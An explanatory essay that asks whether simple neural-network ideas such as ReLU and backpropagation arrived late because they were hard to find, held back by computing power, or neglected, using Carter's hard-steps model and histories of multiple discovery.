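# Long-Delayed Ideas in AI Research as Evidence of Design-Hard Steps

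## What is a hard step, and what would one be in AI research?

Modern artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, whose design depends on ideas that are mostly short to state. Some of these ideas came into general use decades after someone first wrote them down. A clear example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The Wikipedia article *Rectified linear unit* traces it to a 1941 model of biological neurons by Alston Householder, and *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements* (Fukushima, 1969) used it in a layered network for picking out visual features. Before 2010, though, most networks used a smooth S-shaped curve called the sigmoid instead. According to an older version of the Wikipedia article, *Rectifier (neural networks)*, researchers found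 only in 2011 that ReLU trains deep networks better.

Forty years is a long time for so small a formula. Perhaps ideas of this kind are hard to find, or hard to recognise as useful, even for clever people who are looking. Or perhaps only slow computers and small datasets held the idea back. The difference matters for predicting how fast AI can progress, because money can buy computers, but nobody can predict when a search that depends on luck will succeed. The term "hard steps", for the difficult steps in such a search, comes from the study of how intelligent life evolved.

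### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function such as the sigmoid or ReLU. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. ReLU turns that into 0, and the sigmoid turns it into about 0.12. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

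A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It usually starts with random weights and a collection of examples called the training data, such as correctly labeled photographs. The network produces an answer for some of the examples, and the program measures the error. For every weight, the program then calculates whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. It moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process, called gradient descent, is often repeated millions of times.

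The computation all this takes is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a simple network takes roughly six operations per weight for each example. A network with a million weights that goes ten times through a million examples therefore needs about 60 trillion FLOP. That takes a minute on a machine that performs a trillion operations per second, but almost two years on one that performs a million. A researcher using the slower machine would have to wait almost two more years to try the same network with a different activation function.

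### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter devised the model to explain a coincidence. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) points out that life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, and that the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. The evolution of animals and the burning of stars are not directly related, so one would expect the two durations to differ by an enormous factor, but they differ by a factor of about two.

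Carter asked how long intelligent observers would typically take to evolve if their star never burned out. If the typical time were much shorter than the Sun's life, humans should have evolved early in that life. If it were much longer, most planets like Earth would never produce observers, and the few exceptions would produce them at some point before their star burned out, with no reason for it to happen early. Carter thought it too much of a coincidence to assume, without evidence, that the typical time matched the Sun's life. He therefore concluded that the typical time is much longer and that civilisations are rare.

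Carter supposed that evolution has to pass through a number of steps, each with a fixed probability of happening per unit of time. A hard step is a necessary step so improbable that its expected wait far exceeds the time available. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on how much time there is. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates this with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but getting them counts as a hard step if there is time for only a dozen.

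The economist Robin Hanson set out what follows when the steps must come in a fixed order. Write $r_i$ for the probability per unit of time of step $i$ once the previous step is complete, and $T$ for the length of the window. The chance of completing all $n$ steps in time is then approximately

$$P \approx r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n \, \frac{T^n}{n!}$$

provided that every $r_i T$ is far below 1. The derivation is short. The wait for step $i$ has the probability density $r_i e^{-r_i t}$. When $r_i t$ is tiny the exponential is close to 1, so the density is simply $r_i$, the same for a short wait as for a longer one. As Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, observed, the joint density of all the waits is then just the product of the rates. It remains to count the combinations of waits that fit inside the window, and these fill a volume of $T^n/n!$.

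Suppose a planet has a window of 4 billion years and three hard steps, with expected waits of 40, 100 and 400 billion years. The values of $r_i T$ are 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01. Their product is 0.00004, and dividing it by 3! = 6 gives a probability of success of about 0.0000067, or one planet in 150,000. Doubling the window makes success about eight times as likely.

On the lucky planets, every combination of waits that fits is about equally likely, so the three dates are distributed like three random points on a line 4 billion years long. On average, they divide the line into four equal parts. In general, the steps fall about $T/(n+1)$ apart, with a stretch of the same average length left over at the end. The step that would normally take 40 billion years therefore takes about a billion on these planets, and so does the step that would normally take 400 billion. The rates determine how many planets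 succeed but have almost no effect on the dates on a planet that did. Each gap in this example has a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion years, so the steps on a single planet will seldom be evenly spaced.

Hanson's illustration mixes easy and hard steps. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by blind trial, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare runs that succeed, the two quickest locks take an average of 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their normal times, while the 10-hour and 100-hour locks average 0.24 hours each. The pattern does not depend much on the details. In a later blog post, *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson described work by the statistician David Aldous that extends it to branching paths and to some cases where the chance of success changes with time.

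The best support for the mathematics comes from cancer research, where there are plenty of repeated trials. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven particular mutations to become cancerous, each with an expected wait much longer than a lifetime. But a body has some 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The timing of cancers follows the power law that the model predicts.

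We have only one planet's history from which to estimate the number of hard steps, and the estimates have changed. In 1983 Carter inferred one or two, assuming that Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. By 2007 some climate research had cut that to about 1 billion, and Carter raised his estimate to five or six. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) object more fundamentally in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there were no hard steps at all. In their view, the early Earth was unfit for complex cells or animals, and the long gaps in the record are the time it took to become fit for them. They do not claim to have refuted Carter, but their proposal resembles the view that AI's late ideas were late because computers were not ready. In both cases, a late arrival can be due to unready conditions rather than an unlucky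 search.

### Why observers cannot trust their own past

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom applied the model to AI in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They examined an argument that Hans Moravec and David Chalmers had each made. It holds that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it too, and before very long. Shulman and Bostrom found two separate inferences in this argument. The first is that because evolution produced intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution. The second is that because it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.

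Hard steps undermine the inference about evolution. Suppose that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$ ever reaches the human level. Its inhabitants would find that every necessary step had taken place in their past, just as they would if nearly every living planet produced intelligence. Planets where evolution failed to reach that level have no one to report the failure. Human intelligence may therefore have needed several strokes of luck, which humans were bound to find in their own ancestry. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, later showed statistically that, after accounting for this selection effect, the likelihood of the dates in the fossil record does not fall to zero even as the expected waits grow without limit.

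How much this should worry anyone depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, which makes extreme hardness very improbable. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers, and human existence alone does not settle how hard intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence that this selection effect could not explain. Octopuses and crows have good memories and use tools. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own line of descent, but that does not explain why it also appeared in molluscs.

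Hard steps also tend to fall far apart, so the model implies with high confidence that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence counts against extreme hardness once nervous systems existed. We can infer much less from it about earlier steps, and an octopus brain may work on principles that do not scale up to human intelligence.

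### Hard for evolution, hard for a designer

A step that was very hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Natural selection acts on everything that affects survival, including the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems, while an engineer can select for intelligence directly. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, which an engineer could avoid. Engineers can skip some problems entirely because computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules cells use to handle energy. And a population can get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse, while an engineer may notice the problem and start again with a different design.

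These advantages are probably large, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a cleverer search would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. They estimated that a computer would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second to simulate, in one year, all the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform $10^{16}$.

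Evolution has the advantage of making far more attempts than researchers can. Shulman and Bostrom quote a very rough estimate, by Eric Baum, that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. A few thousand researchers can make only a tiny fraction of that many attempts, so they depend on choosing them well. They can do so when a half-right solution works half as well as the right one, because its partial success is a hint. Hanson's locks provide no such hints. A lock with four of its five dials right stays as firmly shut as one with all five wrong, so intelligence is not much help in opening it.

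A design-hard step would be roughly this kind of step, but one that intelligent researchers, as well as blind evolution, would need a very long search to find. It could be as simple as max(0, x), if nothing in the behaviour of sigmoid networks pointed towards that function. People can also fail to look for a better method because the one everyone already uses is tolerable. Shulman and Bostrom describe how an early type of nervous system might occupy the niches in which a better type would have to start. They thought it conceivable that engineers would run into similar dead ends, although people are better than evolution at changing their approach.

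Only design-hard steps affect the speed of engineering, and the fossil record cannot identify them because no engineers took part in evolution. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged this gap in the evolutionary argument for AI. They noted that inferring engineers' success from evolution's success requires separate evidence about how good researchers are at finding new tricks. AI's own history is an obvious source of that evidence, because the researchers were intelligent, wanted the result, and left dated papers.

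### What does not carry over from planets to research

Nobody's existence depends on AI research having succeeded. If the field had never found a use for ReLU, historians could still study its failure. Hard steps on a planet look evenly spaced only because we exclude the planets that missed the deadline, which makes it difficult to tell from the timing how hard each step was. AI research has no such exclusion, so a step with a discovery rate of $r$ per year takes $1/r$ years on average if the rate holds steady, and slower steps tend to show longer gaps. Evenly spaced breakthroughs in the history of AI would therefore not be a sign of hard steps, and uneven gaps would not be evidence against them.

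The same change makes it possible to rule out some hypotheses from the record. Suppose that three ideas, needed in order, each had an expected wait of 1,000 years, and that the field found all three within 70. By the formula above, the chance of that is $0.07^3/6$, or about one in 17,500. Such a low probability is strong evidence against the hypothesis in a research field, though it would not be on a planet, where observers exist only if every step happened. Some selection remains, because people prefer to write the histories of fields that worked, but there are not tens of thousands of comparable fields for them to choose from. So the ideas that researchers have already found were very unlikely to be as hard as the evolutionary steps Carter had in mind. It is less clear whether some of them needed several decades of real searching.

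The assumption of constant rates does not carry over to AI research either. Carter could leave changes in the rates out of his model because they would make little difference compared with the scatter in the dates. In AI research, the discovery rate, the probability per year that someone finds an idea not yet found, must depend on how many people are looking and how many experiments their computers let them run. A long delay may therefore include very little searching. Fifty people working on a problem for forty years put in 2,000 years of labour, which a field of 10,000 people would match in about ten weeks.

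### Conception, demonstration and adoption

It is also easy to date the wrong event, which is already a problem with the fossil record. The earliest known large complex cells appear at about the time oxygen came to dominate the atmosphere. Hanson suggested that one or more hard steps might have happened earlier, in populations too small to leave a trace, and that the results spread only when the air changed. The fossils would then show when complex cells became common, which could be long after they first evolved.

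For ideas, the papers allow a finer division by three dates: conception, when someone first states the idea; demonstration, when someone first shows it working on a problem that people care about; and adoption, when it comes into wide use. The time before conception can be a search for the idea. Once a formula is in print, no one has to search for it, but demonstration may still have to wait for someone to try it in the right combination with other methods, or for a computer fast enough or a dataset large enough for the trial to show anything. Between demonstration and adoption, the obstacles are more likely to be habit, lack of publicity and the software that people already have.

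The conception of max(0, x) dates to 1969 at the latest, or to 1941 if Householder's model of biological neurons counts. Its demonstration came around 2011 if that means showing a clear advantage over the sigmoid in deep networks, or much earlier if Fukushima's own use of the function counts. Adoption followed within a few years of the 2011 result. Almost all of the delay therefore came after conception, so it is poor evidence that the formula was hard to think of. It could still be evidence that the formula's value was hard to discover, which would be a different kind of search, through combinations of known parts.

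## How can a hard search be told from a wait for computers and data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superhuman AI, treat the late arrival of simple ideas as a sign that such ideas are hard to find. Their argument is in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A programmer who reads about gradient descent, they write, may think it simple enough to try at once, but will probably run into an error because some weight has grown too large. Training a network with several layers takes several tricks. One is to divide the random starting weights by a constant, so that the next layer's sums stay moderate. Another is to use max(0, x) in place of the sigmoid. A third is to take larger steps when the gradients, the measured effects of the weights on the network's error, are tiny but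 keep pointing the same way. These tricks sound obvious afterwards, but by their dating the field went without them for decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers often find a simple, practical solution only after they "have tried and failed for decades", and that nobody can count on finding one within two years of needing it. They worry about the insights needed to make superintelligence safe. If inventors can find those only by trial and error, and a failed attempt could kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares would stop the inventors.

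Their examples don't support a claim that strong. They chose fixes that came late, so we can't use the examples to estimate how often fixes come late. We also can't determine from the dates how much of each delay anyone spent searching.

In a 2019 draft called *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern blames the cost of computing for deep learning's delay. Gwern argues that with the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive neural networks years earlier on existing supercomputers, and the results would have justified more spending. But finding those techniques required running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for that. On this account, the search had to wait until trials were cheap enough for people with almost no funding to fail repeatedly.

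Gwern therefore sees no alternate history in which neural networks triumph in the 1970s. Backpropagation finds how the error changes with every weight in one backward pass. Gwern thinks that introducing it as early as the 1950s would have made little difference, because there was so little to use it on. By Gwern's account, residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, appeared in the 1980s but had no effect until others reinvented them in 2015. In this view, researchers had plenty of good ideas but lacked the results to identify them.

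Competition for funding made matters worse. While computers are weak and data scarce, a researcher can usually get better performance by building human knowledge into a program than by letting it learn. The most general learning methods therefore look worst when a field is deciding what to fund, and losing that funding makes them look even worse.

Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come." That is true, but it is weak evidence that a lack of compute had delayed the algorithms. Computers have improved in every decade since the 1940s, so every late idea came after faster computers, whatever delayed it.

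### Trials per year

Both accounts predict long trial and error, so the length of a delay cannot distinguish them. They differ on what limits the speed of the search. Yudkowsky and Soares write about years of human effort, while Gwern writes about the number of experiments people can afford.

If an idea takes 1,000 trials to find, a field that runs 25 trials a year will need 40 years. If trials get cheaper and the field doubles the number it runs every two years, half of all the trials it has ever run will fall within the last two years, and a search that needs ten times as many trials will finish less than seven years later. The cost of some experiments has fallen much faster. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, put the cost of training a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years,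 or about 2.5-fold a year. If the number of trials grew at that pace, a search that needs ten times as many would take only two and a half years longer.

If Gwern is right, the date of an idea depends mainly on how much a trial costs and only weakly on how hard the idea was to find, so the history of AI would be a poor record of difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry would remain, because nobody can count on having a safety method in advance if people can recognise it only after thousands of large experiments.

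### Neglect

People may also have had an idea and the means to test it, but not believed in it enough to try. Ilya Sutskever was one of the researchers behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. In remarks that Gwern quotes, he said that before the breakthrough the ideas were all there, but the field lacked labelled data, compute and "conviction" that the combination would work.

There is some evidence that people doubted both neural networks and ImageNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton course that left the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. They had produced impressive results around 1990, but progress then stalled, and many researchers moved to methods with more elegant mathematics. A mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who built the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, that she had taken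 her idea "way too far". Neural networks later won over the field with their results on ImageNet.

Li's experience suggests that when AI researchers seem to be waiting for data, part of the delay may come from neglecting the work of collecting it. Chips got faster because millions of people bought computers and video games, so AI researchers could wait for the benefit. But a large set of labelled photographs exists only if someone decides to make it.

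In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton separates neglect from ignorance by describing a possible solution with three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that a scientist will think of it at the outset, its usefulness *u*, and the scientist's prior knowledge *v* of that usefulness. A solution with low *p*, high *u* and low *v* is a creative discovery. The scientist could not tell beforehand that it would work, so finding it requires generating and testing candidates. If *p* is low but *v* is high, the scientist has reason to know that the solution is useful but fails to produce it, which Simonton calls irrational suppression.

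Simonton's numbers describe one person's mind, so applying them to a whole field takes care. Most sceptics of neural networks sincerely doubted that the method worked, and Gwern concedes that its supporters had no compelling argument to offer them. Such doubt is reasonable if the decisive experiment is too expensive, but it becomes neglect when the experiment is cheap and people still don't run it.

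AI in general sometimes had attention and money. From 1983 to 1993 the US military's research agency funded a large programme of faster chips, robotics and expert systems, which are programs built from rules that human experts supply. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the programme's history, Gwern judges the results mixed, perhaps because the time was not ripe for many of its goals. This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently determined sponsor could have made AI advance sooner. It is less informative about neural networks, because a sponsor can spend heavily on AI while neglecting the approach that later works.

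### Four tests

Four questions about an idea's history help to separate these explanations. The table gives the answer that each explanation leads one to expect.

| Question | Hard search | Wait for computers and data | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon did the idea follow the problem it solves? | Decades later, with many people trying | Soon after machines were good enough for the problem to arise | Perhaps soon, but few people took it up |
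| Did several groups find it at once? | Rarely | Often, once the machines were ready | Perhaps several times, years apart |
| Would it have paid off on the machines of its day? | Yes | No, or only on the very largest | Yes |
| Could people have afforded the experiment that reveals it? | Yes, had they known which one to run | No | Yes |

The time between problem and solution is most relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires that people had the problem all along. A fix for problems in twenty-layer networks is useless while nobody can train twenty layers, so the search should be measured from when people began to try and fail. If the fix came two years after that, the search was short, even if someone could have written the formula down in 1950.

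It is often hard to say when a problem began, because people can live with a defect for years believing it to be unavoidable. If every network trains slowly, researchers may recognise slow training as a problem only when someone shows them a network that trains fast. A historian who measures the delay from that moment will find almost none, and will miss the years in which a better method could have been found.

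Anyone can now test whether an idea would have worked on old machines by running it at the old scale, although a success would not show that anyone at the time could have discovered it. In 2023, the blogger dynomight estimated how long it would have taken to train GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2005. Training GPT-2 took something like 10²¹ FLOP. The 2005 computer, BlueGene/L, was a $290 million machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory and could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the training would have taken about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

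The hardware to train GPT-2 existed in 2005, 14 years before GPT-2 did. The training text may not have been available, since one reader doubted that anyone could have collected the 40 gigabytes of web pages then. Nobody had the design yet, and if finding it had taken 100 failed full-size training runs, those runs would have occupied BlueGene/L for 11 years.

Researchers normally try ideas on small networks and enlarge the ones that work. Much of the disagreement about AI's past is therefore about whether small experiments were informative. If a trick helps a small network as much as a large one, people could have found it with little compute, so a long delay suggests a hard search or neglect. Small trials would have misled them about a trick that helps only at scale. In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern describes rereading old papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds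 of data, but too little data and compute to make it work. Minor adjustments to an established design then outperformed them.

Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* reproduces a recollection by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had hoped that a big enough random network might by luck learn to picture things. He eventually decided that either the idea was bad or it needed thousands or millions of neurons, but he could not afford the machine that would have shown which.

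Whether an experiment was affordable also depends on whose budget is used. Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist well before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. He expected AI to have to wait for cheap machines. The network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 ran on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. In 2005, a weapons laboratory could have paid for an experiment that a graduate student could not afford, and the laboratory's lack of interest could count as neglect. The fairest standard is probably the budget of a well-equipped research group of the time, since such groups did most of the searching.

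Dynomight adds a thought experiment in which civilisation collapses and people eventually rebuild the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful model of text. Dynomight guesses that they would build one sooner than we did, because they would know that the effort was worth making. If so, part of the real delay came from not knowing that such a model was possible. The guess is plausible, but it can't be tested directly.

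### Two discoveries in the same year

Simultaneous discovery is the test with the longest history, and it comes with some simple mathematics. Take an idea with a steady discovery rate of one in 20 per year, so that the average wait is 20 years. Once someone finds it, suppose that everyone else goes on searching without hearing the news. The chance that a second person finds it within a year is

$$1 - e^{-1/20} \approx 0.049$$

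or about 5%. The chance of two further discoveries in that year is only about one in 800. If a new generation of computers has just made the idea easy, so that the average wait is now six months, the chance of a second discovery within a year is $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86%. A near-simultaneous pair is therefore about 18 times as likely for an idea that has just become easy as for one that still takes 20 years.

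That ratio would be impressive if the discovery rate stayed constant. But suppose a field of 50 people makes one discovery every 20 years on average, and then grows to 1,000 people. If the computers and each person's chance of finding the idea stay the same, the rate rises to one per year, and the probability of a second discovery within a year is 63%.

Steady growth weakens the test further. If the total number of trials ever run doubles every two years, it rises by 41% each year. A second discovery will then follow within a year of the first if it takes fewer than 41% as many additional trials as the first took. When every trial has the same small chance of success, the probability of this is 0.41/1.41, or 29%. If the total multiplies by 2.5 each year, the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Neither figure depends on how many trials the idea needs on average, so at a given growth rate, an idea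 that takes a million trials is as likely to have two discoverers within a year as one that takes a thousand.

The formula assumes that the discoverers are independent, but researchers attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so one hint can lead several groups to the same idea. Several papers proposed forms of attention in 2014, for instance, and one would have to know what each group had read before counting them as separate discoveries.

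Historians can also be too generous in matching old ideas to new ones. Now that we know max(0, x) matters, it is easy to find it in a 1941 model of neurons, whose author was not trying to train anything. The count depends heavily on how strictly one defines a match. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where a match meant two teams working on closely related proteins, 2.9% of proteins had more than one discoverer. Under American patent law, a match meant two inventors claiming substantively the same invention, and at most 0.02% of patents met that standard. The two fields differ in many ways, but the definitions probably explain much of this more than hundredfold gap.

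### Do multiple discoveries show that an idea was ripe?

Sociologists have argued about this for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they inferred that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. A standard example is the electric lamp, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented in 1879. The Psychologist describes how a sociologist can easily conclude that someone would have produced it that year without them.

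The sociologist Robert Merton took the thesis further in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiple and that those made only once need special explanation. Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he cautioned that discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. We usually do not know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so we cannot say how much effort makes a solution likely within a given time.

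In two studies from 1978 and 1979, whose abstracts appear in *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton tried to estimate how many possible discoveries nobody had made. The studies build on a chance model in which many people each have a small probability of making a given discovery. The number who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of discoverers per idea. If that average is 1, about 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. The ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two is one third of the average, so a list of known multiple discoveries is enough to estimate the average and then the number of ideas everyone missed.

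The Poisson model accounted for almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. In the later study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the data better than either the spirit of the times or individual genius. Simonton inferred that a large proportion of potential discoveries fail altogether. In the example with an average of one discoverer per idea, more than 40% of the ideas that are found have more than one discoverer, but over a third of the available ideas are never found. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with a large role for luck.

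The estimate of missed ideas is an extrapolation, since nobody can list discoveries that were never made. It also assumes that ideas are about equally easy to find. If some are easy and some very hard, a list of multiples will contain mostly the easy ones, and we can learn little from it about the rest.

Rates measured in modern science suggest that long waits are ordinary, so a delay of two decades may need no explanation beyond a shortage of people looking. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implied that a competitor would reach the result first on about 2.5% of projects. Using a rate of 2–3% a year, Clancy calculates that if a researcher dropped an idea, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody else would publish it in the next 20 years. For an important idea that attracts more people, with a rate of 10% a year, the chance falls to 12%. These figures assume a constant rate, which Clancy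 does not take for granted.

Capable people can evidently miss a reachable idea for a long time even when computers are hardly the obstacle, as happened in Cold War mathematics. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades, and each side developed areas that the other barely touched. After the barriers fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

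Clancy suspects that ideas are most at risk when their importance is clear only in retrospect. In structural biology, the most sought-after group of proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group, because scientists could predict which results would matter. Nobody had a comparable reason to examine max(0, x) while the sigmoid seemed good enough.

Merton also noticed that scientists have often published findings that did not become part of the science until others rediscovered them. Several discoveries of the same idea scattered over 30 years are therefore a sign that the idea was neglected or that nobody had the means to test it.

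## Why was backpropagation ignored until 1986?

Almost every neural network in use today learns by backpropagation. The method became popular through a 1986 paper in *Nature* by the psychologist David Rumelhart, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and their colleague Ronald Williams. By then the full method had existed for 16 years, and engineers had been using something very close to it for 26. Backpropagation is based on the chain rule, which students learn in their first calculus course and which Leibniz wrote down in 1676.

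### One backward pass

The smallest network that needs backpropagation has one hidden unit, which sits between the input and the output. The hidden unit multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ and applies the sigmoid to get $h$. The output unit multiplies $h$ by a second weight $w_2$ to get the answer $y$. Let $x = 2$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, and suppose the right answer is 1. Then $w_1x = 1$, so $h$ is 0.731 and $y$ is 1.462, which is 0.462 too high. The error, measured as half the square of the difference, is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2 = 0.107$.

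The chain rule lets us multiply effects along a chain, starting from the end. A tiny increase in $y$ raises the error by 0.462 times as much. A tiny increase in $w_2$ raises $y$ by $h$, or 0.731, times as much, so it raises the error by 0.462 × 0.731 = 0.338 times as much. An increase in $h$ raises $y$ by twice as much, because $w_2$ is 2, so its effect on the error is 0.924. One step further back, the slope of the sigmoid is $h(1-h) = 0.1966$, and an increase in $w_1$ raises the hidden unit's sum by twice as much, because $x$ is 2. The effect of $w_1$ is therefore 0.924 × 0.1966 × 2 = 0.363. In symbols,

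$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = (y-1)\,h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = (y-1)\,w_2\,h(1-h)\,x$$

Both effects are positive, so both weights should go down. Subtracting half of each effect from its weight gives $w_1 = 0.318$ and $w_2 = 1.831$. The answer is now 1.198, and the error has fallen from 0.107 to 0.020.

One could get nearly the same information by changing a weight slightly and running the network again. Raising $w_1$ to 0.51 adds 0.00365 to the error, or 0.365 per unit of weight, which is close to the figure from the chain rule. But a network with $N$ weights needs $N$ extra runs. At two operations per weight per run, those runs take about $2N^2$ operations, while a forward and a backward pass together take about $6N$. For 1,000 weights, that is about 2 million operations compared with 6,000.

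The program saves computation by reusing results. The figure 0.924 is the effect of the hidden unit's output on the error. If 100 weights fed into that unit, the program would calculate this figure once and use it for all of them. If the unit fed several outputs, the program would add up its effects on the error through each one.

Marvin Minsky once experimented with a learning machine he called Jitters, but never published the work. Paul Werbos, who worked out backpropagation as a Harvard graduate student, read the technical report. By his account, the machine estimated one derivative per cycle by changing one variable and measuring the result. With 1,000 adjustable variables, it would have needed 1,000 cycles to estimate which way to adjust them all. Werbos thought this failure had turned Minsky against the whole approach.

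### What each inventor had and lacked

Control engineers were the first to calculate effects backward through a chain of stages. The outcome of a rocket's flight depends on the thrust at every earlier moment, so planning the flight requires knowing how a small change at each moment would affect the outcome. These moments form a chain, much like the layers of a neural network. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, traces the backward calculation to papers by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, and credits Stuart Dreyfus with a simpler derivation in 1962 that used only the chain rule. These engineers passed effects back one stage at a time. They did not explicitly address connections that skip a stage or the computation saved when most connections are absent, although Schmidhuber allows that they may have found such extensions obvious.

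| Date | Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | A backward pass through the stages of a controlled system | Any application to neural networks |
| 1967–68 | Shun-Ichi Amari, with his student Saito | Gradient descent in a network with two trainable layers, running on a computer | A method as efficient as backpropagation |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | The general method, with program code | Any mention of neural networks |
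| 1971–74 | Werbos | The general method and a plan to train neural networks with it | A sponsor for the neural-network part |
| 1982 | Werbos | A published proposal to use it in neural networks | Readers |
| 1982 | Rumelhart, with Hinton and Williams | The method, with sigmoid units | Confidence that it was worth pursuing |
| 1986 | The same three | Demonstrations that impressed other researchers | |

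Linnainmaa's master's thesis was in Finnish and was about how rounding errors build up in long calculations, so neural network researchers were unlikely to come across it. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France also described similar methods in 1985, apparently without knowing of Rumelhart's work.

Schmidhuber has long complained that Hinton receives credit for other people's inventions. In a 2020 reply reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields. Hinton claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations. Despite their dispute over credit, both men agree that others invented the method before Rumelhart.

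### Units with no slope

Neural network researchers in the early 1960s knew they lacked a general way to train the intermediate layers of a network. J. K. Hawkins wrote in a 1961 review that nobody had found one. Three American groups were trying, led by Frank Rosenblatt, by Bernard Widrow at Stanford, and by a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that included Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson. Olazaran interviewed several of these researchers for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Rosen remembered the problem as the most critical one and said everybody was aware of it. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" and that he could not imagine any way to solve it.

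Their units were switches, which gave 1 if the weighted sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden unit in the example above is a switch with its threshold at zero. Its output is 1 whether $w_1$ is 0.49, 0.5 or 0.51. The slope is zero, so the chain rule gives zero for the effect of $w_1$, even though the answer is wrong. The output changes only when $w_1$ crosses zero, where it jumps and has no slope, so gradient descent cannot train such a unit.

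The idea of the neuron as an on-off switch came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as all-or-nothing devices and treated their activity as logic, and most people who built artificial neurons followed them. On-off neurons also suited the digital electronics of the time.

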